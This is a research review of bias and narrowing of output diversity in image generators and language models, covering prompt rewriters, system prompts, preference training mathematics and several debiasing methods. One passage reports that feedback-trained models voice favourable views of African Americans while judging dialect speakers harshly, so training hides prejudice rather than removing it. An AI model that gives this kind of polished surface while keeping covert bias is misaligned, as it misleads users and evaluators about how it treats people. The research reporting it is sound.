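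Evidence for a wider range of countries is only correlational. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro for pictures of people from 206 countries and territories cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football or working on a laptop. Traditional clothing appeared in 28% of the pictures overall and in 70% of those for the Middle East and North Africa. Some people were jogging or playing football in clothes unsuited to sport.

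DALL·E 3's rewriter added the word "traditional" to 50.3% of the prompts behind pictures with traditional clothing, and to 16.6% of the others. From these figures, about 58% of prompts with the added word led to traditional clothing, compared with 21% of prompts without it. The activity shown explains some of this large gap. The word appeared in 88% of the rewrites about cooking, often perhaps to describe the food, and in 1% of those about laptops, where pictures mostly showed only the upper body. The rewriter also can't be the whole explanation, because half of the pictures with traditional clothing came from rewrites without the word. Gemini 3 Pro, which doesn't return its rewrites, showed traditional clothing almost as often (26% of pictures, compared with 31% for DALL·E 3).

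Alsudais also found a reason why such additions might survive a developer's testing. Developers often use automatic scores to check whether a picture matches its prompt. All three scoring models in the study gave higher scores to pictures with traditional clothing, though no prompt had mentioned clothing. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, gave these pictures an average of 80 points out of 100 and other pictures 74. A developer who chose a rewriter for its high matching scores could therefore end up with the more stereotyped one.

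### Gender and race in the system prompt

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, looked for a similar effect on gender, age, race and appearance. (This is a different team from the one that developed entanglement-free attention.) Many recent image generators process the prompt with a language model, which has its own system prompt. Qwen-Image's default system prompt, for example, contains instructions for the language model to describe the colours, shapes, sizes and positions of things in the picture, but doesn't mention gender or race.

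Park and colleagues tested eight generators, four with such a language model and four with simpler text encoders. Their 1,024 prompts cover 256 occupations at four levels of detail: the occupation alone, the occupation with one attribute ("a female civil engineer"), the occupation with an attribute and an activity, and a long description that a language model wrote. Each generator made ten pictures per prompt, and another model labelled the people in them.

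The bias score measures how far the shares are from equal, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. It leaves out any attribute that the prompt specifies. The generators with language models had higher bias scores at every level of detail, and they also matched the prompts better. But this comparison can't isolate the language model's effect, because the two sets of generators also differ in size, training data and much else.

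More detailed prompts also generally led to more bias, partly because specifying one attribute can narrow the others. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. The language model that wrote the long descriptions also added genders and ages that the original prompts didn't specify, for instance by turning "a credit analyst" into a woman in her late twenties.

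To examine the system prompt, Park and colleagues had the language model write out how it had interpreted a neutral prompt. The text often contained words for gender, age or race, which were much less common without the system prompt. The text matched the attributes of the people in the pictures 64% of the time.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 80% of the texts and 80% of the pictures showed men, they would agree on gender 68% of the time by chance. Some of the generators also never turn the prompt into new text. Qwen-Image, for instance, passes the language model's internal signals straight to the image network. For these generators, the written-out text is a way to inspect those signals rather than a rewritten prompt.

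A more direct test is to remove the system prompt and measure bias in the pictures. Average bias fell only slightly, from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5, another generator of this kind. The default system prompt may put gendered words into the text, but most of the skew in the pictures remains without it.

### Writing a new system prompt for each request

Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, replaces the default system prompt instead of removing it. For each request, the language model first works out which stereotypes the prompt might lead to, then writes a new system prompt that tries to avoid them but keeps whatever the user specified. The generator processes the original request under this new system prompt. FairPro requires no training and increases the total time by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA 1.5.

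The researchers compared it with simpler options on the prompts that named only an occupation. Lower scores mean less bias.

| Treatment | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction for every request | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt for fairness | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

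A fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly more biased, so one general sentence about diversity may not be enough to reduce bias. Rewriting the user's prompt made little difference. One rewrite changed "a doctor" to "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't specify the professional's demographic traits.

FairPro worked best, but a lot of bias remained. Across all levels of detail, it lowered Qwen-Image's gender score from 0.925 to 0.816. The paper uses three gender categories, so a generator that produces equal numbers of men and women and nobody else still scores 0.5. If the pictures showed only men and women, the drop in score means the more common gender's share fell from about 95% to about 87% for Qwen-Image, and from about 94% to 84% for SANA 1.5. Age bias barely improved in either generator.

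FairPro also made the pictures for one prompt less alike. For occupations alone, their average CLIP similarity fell from 0.895 to 0.856 in Qwen-Image and from 0.871 to 0.744 in SANA 1.5. Variety also rose on a second measure, which compares finer visual detail. Bias therefore fell while overall output diversity rose, and few debiasing studies measure both. Part of the gain comes from the wider range of people shown. SANA 1.5's pictures also matched their prompts a little less well (0.262, down from 0.275), and pictures that drift from the prompt usually differ more from each other.

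### Variety between countries and within one

Even a rewriter without stereotypes can make pictures more alike, because each added detail leaves less of the picture unspecified. In *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) made six pictures from the first sentence of a long prompt, six from its first three sentences and six from the whole text. On all four generators they tested, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell as the prompt got longer. Details the prompt left open, such as hairstyle and background, also varied less. DALL·E 3's rewrites in Alsudais's study averaged nearly four sentences, so the effect probably matters for ordinary products too.

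A rewriter can make up for this by writing something different each time. Ruan and colleagues split the entropy of the pictures X for a user's prompt c into two parts:

H(X | c) = Σ p(c′ | c) · H(X | c′) + I(X; C′ | c)

Here c′ is one possible rewrite and p(c′ | c) is its probability. The first part is the average variety among pictures from the same rewrite. The second part, the mutual information between picture and rewrite, is the variety that comes from differences between rewrites. If the rewriter always returns the same text, the second part is zero.

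Using several different rewrites can make pictures more diverse but less faithful to the original prompt. When Ruan and colleagues had a language model expand their long prompts in several ways, Qwen-Image's Vendi score rose from 1.73 to 3.20, out of a possible 6. But the pictures' score for containing what the original prompt described fell from 87% to 42%. The drop would probably be smaller with short prompts, which have fewer details to lose.

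The same formula applies to countries if c′ stands for the country in the prompt. Suppose a generator can draw eight kinds of setting, and that pictures of Finland, Switzerland, Egypt and Mexico are each spread evenly over all eight. Now add a rewriter that gives each country two settings of its own:

| | Variety within a country | Variety between countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriter | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
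| Two settings per country | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Someone in Finland who asks for a kitchen, a bus stop and a law office would get two settings instead of the previous eight. An evaluator who pooled the pictures from all four countries would find no change, and might even praise the generator for making the countries easy to tell apart.

Urman and colleagues' results for Switzerland and Finland fit this pattern at the level of words. They didn't measure how much the pictures of one country resemble each other, and a stereotype doesn't always make pictures more alike. If Union Jacks really rose from 12% to 40% of the British pictures, the entropy of that feature rose from 0.52 bits to 0.97, so the pictures became more stereotyped but also more varied in this respect. Adding more of a feature makes the pictures more uniform only when it appears in well over half of them, as may have happened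 with the Finnish winter.

People also disagree about how much harm such pictures do. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every generated picture of their country but didn't call any of them demeaning. Ugandan evaluators thought stereotyped pictures could hurt their country's tourism, while the Swiss thought the opposite about theirs.

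## Preference training and the narrowing of language models

Companies train chatbots on people's preferences to make them helpful and harmless, which includes making them less likely to insult or stereotype anyone. But most of the evidence suggests that this training narrows the range of people and opinions in the chatbots' answers, and the mathematics of the training objective helps explain why.

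A developer starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons, but in theory gives the same result.

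### From 60% to 98%

Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before preference training, π(y) the probability afterwards, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from the original. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the penalty, a model could reach the maximum by always giving the single highest-scoring answer.

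The reward comes from the comparisons. If a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns the difference

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

With only two possible answers, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

ln( π(A) / π(B) ) = ln( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

Putting the first equation into the second gives the odds of A after training:

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

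Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, 60% of people prefer A, and β is 0.1. The odds that a person prefers A are 1.5 to 1. Training raises these odds to the power 1/β, which is 10. The result is about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives answer A 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result and report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. For an original model with no leaning either way, the formula gives these shares of A:

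| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Minority views therefore almost disappear. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. With β at 0.1 and an original model that favours none of the four policies, only about one answer in 23,000 would name any of the three less popular ones.

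Preference training reduces ordinary variety in the same way. If 55% of people slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the model will use it 88% of the time. If people are split exactly evenly, training doesn't change the original model's proportions.

That exception matters for group balance. Suppose a model makes the nurse in a story a woman 70% of the time. If raters don't care about the nurse's gender, the share stays at 70%. If 55% of them prefer the story with a woman, it rises to about 95%, and if 55% prefer the story with a man, it falls to 24%. To get an even split, almost exactly 52.1% would have to prefer the man. The trouble is that the reward scores each answer separately, so it can't express a wish for half of each. (Fair-GRPO, the method for image generators, avoids this by scoring each picture against the rest of its batch.)

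Some of this sharpening is useful. In HH-RLHF, a public data set of comparisons from Anthropic, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this to random error. When disagreement comes from error, amplifying the majority preference removes mistakes. But the objective treats a careless rater the same way as one with a different opinion.

### Where the variety goes

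*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence of narrowing by comparing models after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. In summarisation, RLHF made answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. On a second task, following general instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity.

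Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of diversity stage by stage. They used Olmo 3, an open family of language models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The Think branch learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The Instruct branch started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

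The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. DPO reduced variety much more in the Instruct branch, probably because Think had little left to lose. The two branches aren't independent, however, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from a Think model that had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. That fine-tuning recovered part of the loss, leaving Instruct 38% below the base model.

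The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 distinct answers out of 16 to about 1.8. The answers became more uniform in meaning but not in wording. In Think's stories, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader judging by word choice could easily conclude that such a model had become more varied.

Some of the lost variety was worthless, because the base model's answers differed partly because some were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues measured this by repeating the comparison with only the correct answers. Less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% on school and competition mathematics and 83% on a test of following exact instructions.

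Stories have no correct answer to filter by. Training lowered the Vendi score for stories from 6.9 to about 2.6, but another model, acting as judge, preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Six versions of Olmo that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept, on average, 93% of the base model's variety. They were much less capable, answering 50% to 61% of school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

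Turning off Think's written reasoning made the model less accurate, and its answers stayed about as similar to one another as before. A user therefore can't undo the narrowing by asking for a direct answer.

The loss was especially large on questions about contested values. On PRISM, one such set, Think's answers were 78% less varied than the base model's. They still contradicted each other fairly often, which could reflect several viewpoints or just inconsistency. Karouzos and colleagues stress that their measures show how much answers vary but can't identify whose views were lost. They did not count the people in the answers by gender or race on any of the 15 tasks.

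### Models that can no longer argue the other side

A narrow default would be less of a problem if users could override it. A chatbot that suggests meat dishes by default is still useful to a vegan if it changes its suggestions when told about the diet. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models keep this ability after post-training.

Their questions cover six cultural values, each with two sides, such as individualism and collectivism. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable actions, one expressing each side. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model towards each side, 12 in all, and tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of the training. They ran supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They also ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini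 and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With further training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to take the other side. This loss occurred with all three training methods, and a weaker penalty for diverging from the original model made it worse in both RLHF and DPO. When the models answered in their own words, they kept the ability to argue the other side for longer, but it still declined.

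In most failures, the models also couldn't identify which of the two actions matched the view they had been asked to take. Only a small share of failures occurred because the models refused the instruction. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models, which could hardly follow instructions to take the view opposite their default, only to recognise which action expressed which view. Their success at following those instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default views changed little. The two tasks were worded similarly, though, so some of the gain may come from practice with that kind of prompt.

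This test is artificial because the training labels in the main runs all favoured one side, whereas commercial training mixes many aims and raters who disagree. It also concerns values rather than the people a model writes about. Still, it shows that narrowing can affect what a model is able to produce on request, an effect that counting its default answers would not detect.

### Models that are too varied

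Outputs can also be too varied. A simulated survey respondent that picks answers at random gives more varied answers than real people do, but not more accurate ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) therefore compares models with a human population instead of with their earlier versions.

Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If pₐ is the share of answer a, the population's value is

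C = Σ pₐ²

The collision ratio R is the probability that two of the model's answers agree, divided by the probability that two people's answers agree. The model is too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1. In the example where people split 60% to 40%, two people agree 52% of the time. Two answers from the model that answers A 98% of the time agree about 97% of the time, so R is 1.86.

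When someone fine-tunes a model on a limited sample, the expected ratio is

R = 1 + ( variance + squared bias + 2 Σ pₐbₐ ) / C

Here bₐ is the average error in the model's probability for answer a, and the variance comes from differences between training runs. The first two terms can only make the model's answers look too alike. The third can be negative if the model gives too little probability to common answers. For example, if 90% of people choose the first of two answers but a barely trained model gives both equally often, the model's ratio is 0.61.

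Skobelev and colleagues checked this by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages. Models that started from random settings were too varied when trained on the smallest samples and mostly too uniform when trained on larger ones.

Finished chat models also differed from humans in both directions. The researchers compared the structure of four models' programming solutions with that of accepted human solutions. Two Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers and two Gemma models were less varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models were too uniform, with ratios between 1.61 and 2.92.

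### Why the studies disagree on the cause

Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing of language models to the penalty in the preference objective. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the mix of training data, and Skobelev and colleagues attribute it to the limited amount of data. Dierking and colleagues find the same narrowing with three different methods and attribute it to the strength of one-sided training.

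The two results are compatible, and much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. A model that learns from two teachers can match its training data perfectly and still be far narrower than the base model. Karouzos and colleagues would count this narrowing as a loss. By the standard of Skobelev and colleagues, the model would be well calibrated to its teachers, but they are the wrong population.

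The studies also measure different things. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in the model's next-token probabilities from variety among finished answers, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

More data can't solve the problem that Slocum and colleagues describe, because even the best possible solution to the preference objective doesn't reproduce the population's mix of answers. With a million more comparisons, the model in the example would still produce A 98% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues accept this and treat the error from limited data as an additional problem.

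The penalty is the only part of the objective that keeps the model from settling on one answer, so calling it the cause of the narrowing is a little misleading. A heavier penalty would preserve more variety but also keep the model closer to the original, which is less helpful. The final stage of Olmo's training had no such penalty, and variety rose slightly in one branch and fell slightly in the other.

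### What preference training does to bias

A model can become less biased while its outputs become less diverse, because it can respond the same way regardless of a person's group without producing varied responses. The evidence suggests that preference training improves what models say about groups more than how they treat people who seem to belong to them.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested the difference with a method they call matched guise probing. They gave 12 language models short texts, such as tweets, in African American English or Standard American English, and asked what the writer was like. In one version of the test, each pair of texts had the same meaning. The prompts never mentioned race.

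The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans that researchers have recorded since the 1930s. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

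When the prompt named African Americans openly, the answers were much more favourable. The gap between open and covert stereotypes was widest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, whose strongest open stereotypes were all positive and strongest covert ones all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides the prejudice without removing it.

That comparison relies on finished commercial models, which differ in more than their use of human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore did the training themselves. They applied DPO and two other preference methods, ORPO and RLOO, to Llama 3 8B, mostly using Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each personality trait t, they calculated the score

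q(t) = average of ln( P(t | African American English) / P(t | Standard American English) )

over pairs of texts with the same meaning. A positive score means that the model associates the trait more with African American English.

Before training, Llama 3 associated very good and very bad traits with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. DPO raised the trait scores by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so nearly every trait, good or bad, became about 19% more associated with African American English.

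Associations with openly named groups shifted more than those with dialect, by 0.365 on average, though this figure is much less certain because few group names were usable. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made both kinds of association harder to change, with average shifts of 0.053 for dialect and 0.032 for named groups. Training on comparisons that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English didn't remove the pattern either.

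Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more training, came closer to treating good and bad traits alike. But it associated the great majority of traits with Standard American English, so one bias had partly replaced another.

Barnhart and colleagues found negative associations with African Americans even when the prompt named the group, so their training didn't produce the favourable associations that Hofmann and colleagues saw in GPT-4. Both studies found that dialect bias remained after training. Barnhart and colleagues used small models, updated only a limited set of added weights, and had no comparisons designed to reduce dialect bias, so better data might reduce it more.

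The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that earlier work found RLHF made models' language about all groups more positive but left biases similar to those of the original model.

### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues' remedy starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and it penalises answers that the original model would rarely give. In the usual objective, β sets the strength of both. Soft preference learning gives the first its own weight, α:

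Σ π(y) · r(y) + α · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) · ln π₀(y)

H is the entropy of the model's answers. If α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. For two answers, the new optimum is

π(A) / π(B) = ( π₀(A) / π₀(B) )^(β/α) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/α)

If 60% of people prefer answer A, a model trained with β at 0.1 and α at 0.2 gives that answer 88% of the time instead of 98%. Raising α to 1 lowers this to 60%, which matches the share of people who prefer it.

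The formula also flattens the original model's skews. If that model portrayed nurses as women 90% of the time and raters had no preference, setting α to twice β would reduce the share to 75%. The method could therefore improve group balance without group labels, but it would push every pair of options towards an even split, even where that was the wrong target.

Slocum and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on HH-RLHF and measured variety over 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared their method, soft preference learning, with ordinary DPO sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality on all nine combinations of measures. At high temperatures, the model trained with DPO soon produced strings of non-words, while answers from the one trained with soft preference learning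 mostly stayed readable.

Quality still fell as variety rose. The table shows this tradeoff in school mathematics, giving the share of problems with at least one correct answer when α is 10% larger than β.

| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | Soft preference learning, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | Soft preference learning, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
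| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Extra variety helped only when the model made many attempts at hard problems, and a user who asks once would be better off with DPO. Even that gain became uncertain when both methods used min-p, a sampling rule that drops very unlikely tokens.

The closest thing to a test of group balance is an illustration with 100 very short stories about a doctor and a relative. Models trained with ordinary DPO repeatedly used the same name, gender and family relationship, while those trained with soft preference learning varied them more. The illustration used a single prompt and had no target distribution, so it provides little evidence about other roles.

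### Rewarding good answers that are rare

Lanchantin and colleagues leave the DPO objective alone and change the comparisons that go into it. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst. Diverse Preference Optimization pairs the rarest of the good answers, y₊, with the most common of the poor ones, y₋. The loss is the usual one:

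L = −ln σ( β · ln( π(y₊) / π₀(y₊) ) − β · ln( π(y₋) / π₀(y₋) ) )

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Minimising it makes y₊ more likely, relative to the original model, and y₋ less likely. A threshold decides how far below the top score an answer can be and still count as good. At 0% the method is identical to DPO.

In one test, models had to invent a person 10,000 times, giving each a first name, a city of birth and a job. The table shows the number of different entries as a percentage of correctly formatted answers. Both trained versions started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and generated new comparisons throughout training.

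| Model | First names | Cities | Jobs | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 100% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 99.8% |

GPT-4o came up with only about 38 different jobs in 10,000 attempts. Averaged over the three columns, the new method scored 54.1% and DPO 8.5%. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points, and the new method's score is more than six times DPO's. Both methods had about the same score on a separate measure of quality.

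DPO's result is surprising because its comparisons here rewarded only correct formatting. In theory, answers with equal rewards should keep their original proportions, yet the number of different names fell from about 1,390 to 1,160 even though the number of valid answers more than doubled. Training can evidently narrow a model more than the formula for the optimum predicts.

The benefit was smaller in writing. When models listed five words for a story with a given title, the method produced 74.6% more variety than DPO but scored 6.4% lower on quality. When Llama turned these lists into full one-paragraph stories, the gain in different words shrank to 15%, and the quality score was 2.3% lower.

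Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test group balance, and a model that invented only women could still score well on their measures.

### Setting a target for opinions

The method that Dierking and colleagues propose is the closest to the debiasing of image generators, because the developer chooses a target distribution. Stance-distribution matching adds a second penalty to the ordinary objective:

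− γ · Σ s(v) · ln( s(v) / q(v) )

Here s(v) is the share of answers that express view v, q(v) is its target share, and γ is the weight. At the optimum,

s(v) ∝ s₀(v)^(1−k) · q(v)^k, with k = γ / (β + γ)

where s₀ is the share under ordinary RLHF. Suppose that RLHF leads to view A 98% of the time and the target is an even split. With β and γ both at 0.1, the share falls to 88%. With γ at 0.9 it falls to 60%.

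Dierking and colleagues also prove that their method leaves the relative probabilities of answers within each view the same as under RLHF. The method can therefore restore balance between views but adds no diversity within them. A model might give both sides of an argument equally often but express each in a single stock paragraph.

Another model rates the answers, and the program compares the share of answers on each side with the target across all relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet an even target by always taking one side on questions about work and the other on questions about family. Dierking and colleagues think a target across prompts is more natural, since few users ask the same question repeatedly.

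In two preliminary tests, they rewarded one cultural value and set a target mix of views on another. The rewarded value came to dominate, as intended, and the mix of views on the other moved closer to the target. They tested only opinions, but the same penalty could in principle apply to the gender or race of characters in stories.

### Training on people's own answers

Skobelev and colleagues drop preferences and fine-tune the model on answers from the population it should resemble. The loss is the average of −ln π(y) over those answers. It is lowest when the model matches the population's distribution, so if 60% of people answer A, the ideal model answers A 60% of the time. They prove that the gap in collision probability between the population and the model can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them, so a model close enough to the population must also have about as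 much variety.

They fine-tuned four small models on three large surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. After roughly 3,000 examples, the median collision ratio was within 10% of 1 in all 12 combinations of model and survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. One model that started close to the human level rose to 2.22 on the General Social Survey before recovering. On computer programs, fine-tuning moved all four models towards the human level, including the two that had been too varied.

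The collision ratio doesn't measure quality. This kind of fine-tuning imitates poor answers as faithfully as good ones, so it suits simulated surveys better than assistants, whose preference training is meant to favour better answers. It also needs thousands of responses from the right people, and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. Anyone without these has to get variety through the prompt.

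The survey prompts named demographic groups, for example by country, age, sex and race, and the test compared the variety of the model's answers with that of real people in the same group. It therefore measured within-group diversity of opinion, which few studies of debiasing do. Because the researchers chose the group in every prompt, the test didn't measure group balance. Like entropy, the ratio doesn't depend on which answers are common, so a model that reverses a group's 60–40 split still gets a perfect score of 1.

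## Asking language models for varied people and characters

When language models write about an animal whose gender isn't specified, they almost never make it female. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a short story about a talking animal, such as a bear that says it must go to the river. Of the 23,800 stories, 40.6% made the animal male and 2.2% made it female. The other 57.2% did neither, usually by calling the animal "it" or repeating "the bear".

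The researchers varied the animal, the setting and the sampling temperature. Setting and temperature had little effect on the characters' gender, so more randomness would not add many female characters. The animal mattered much more. Over half of the female characters were cats, while only 8 of 3,400 bears were female.

Human writers also favour male animals, though less strongly. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes Walsh's earlier study of 300 popular children's books, in which the majority of the 13 most common animals were usually male. Frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time, while cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. Walsh and journalists at The Pudding, a data journalism outlet, also had about 1,300 people continue a story almost identical to the one later given to the models.

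| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

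The human respondents continued only the version set at a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the fairest comparison is between that figure and the respondents' 13.4%. The respondents were readers of The Pudding who chose to take part, so they may not write like other people.

### Whether neutral language replaced female characters

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral language to guard against gender bias, and that this has nearly erased female characters. Walsh told UW News that the explanation is a hypothesis, because outsiders can't see how companies train most of these models.

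The evidence that a guardrail caused the neutral language is weak. "It" is ordinary English for an animal, and people avoided "he" and "she" in almost half of their stories without any guardrail. One might expect a model trained to be careful about gender to write "they", but only two stories did. Finkley and colleagues also chose animal stories partly because they expected developers to have no guardrails for them, although a habit learned from stories about people could still have spread to animals. Comparing the copies of OLMo 3 from each stage of training would test the guardrail explanation directly, but the study used only a finished version.

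Neutral language also explains less than half of the drop in the share of female animals from 13.4% to 2.8%. If the models had avoided gender as often as they did in the river stories, but had otherwise split the animals between male and female as people do, about 8.7% of the animals would have been female. The rest of the drop comes from the models' heavy use of "he" when they used a gendered pronoun.

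The differences between models suggest the same conclusion. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used neutral language least, so they had the most opportunity to include female characters, but nearly all their gendered characters were male. OLMo 3 used neutral language most, and its split between male and female characters was the closest to people's.

One result does support the hypothesis. In the river stories, the models used gender-neutral language for 98.7% of birds and 88.6% of cats, compared with 64.2% and 52.7% in people's stories. Birds and cats are female comparatively often in children's books, so neutral language may have removed female characters where they were most likely to appear.

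A model that called every animal "it" would satisfy invariance by treating male and female animals the same, but would represent neither sex. Finkley and colleagues want developers to distribute genders more equally across characters, and see neutral language as one of several options.

### An instruction to be diverse

The simplest remedy is to ask for diversity. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Imagine People* by having 12 models from OpenAI and Mistral write "20 diverse user profiles" at a time, each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. Each model wrote 10,000 profiles.

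A further test added an instruction to represent diversity in gender, age, ethnicity, socioeconomic background, abilities and region, and to avoid stereotypes. None of the 16 measures showed a statistically significant improvement.

This doesn't mean that the models ignored the instruction, because the audit doesn't measure group balance. It measures how strongly a person's identity predicts their place in society, for example how strongly gender predicts occupation. The measure is Cramér's V:

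V = √( χ² / (n · min(k − 1, r − 1)) )

Here n is the number of profiles, k and r are the numbers of categories for the two traits, and χ² measures how far the counts are from what we'd expect if the traits were unrelated. Suppose a set contains ten nurses and ten engineers. If all the nurses are women and all the engineers are men, V is 1, the maximum, although the gender split is even. If each occupation has nine women and one man, V is 0, although 90% of the people are women. The audit can therefore find stereotypes that a count of men and women would miss, but it can't detect a shortage of either.

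The test also compared a short request for diversity with a longer one, since the original prompt already contained the word "diverse". The reported changes in severity are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the test covered only six models. With so few, a modest improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

But there is little sign of even a modest improvement. The reported p-values appear to come from a one-sided test, in which a low value means bias fell and a value above 0.5 means it rose on average. If so, bias rose on 14 of the 16 measures.

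When the researchers changed only the number of profiles, the models' scores stayed similar, with agreement of at least 0.83 on every measure (1 is perfect). The longer instruction had a larger effect on how the models compared with each other, with agreement ranging from 0.10 to 0.83. A developer who chooses the least biased model under one prompt may therefore find that it isn't the least biased under another.

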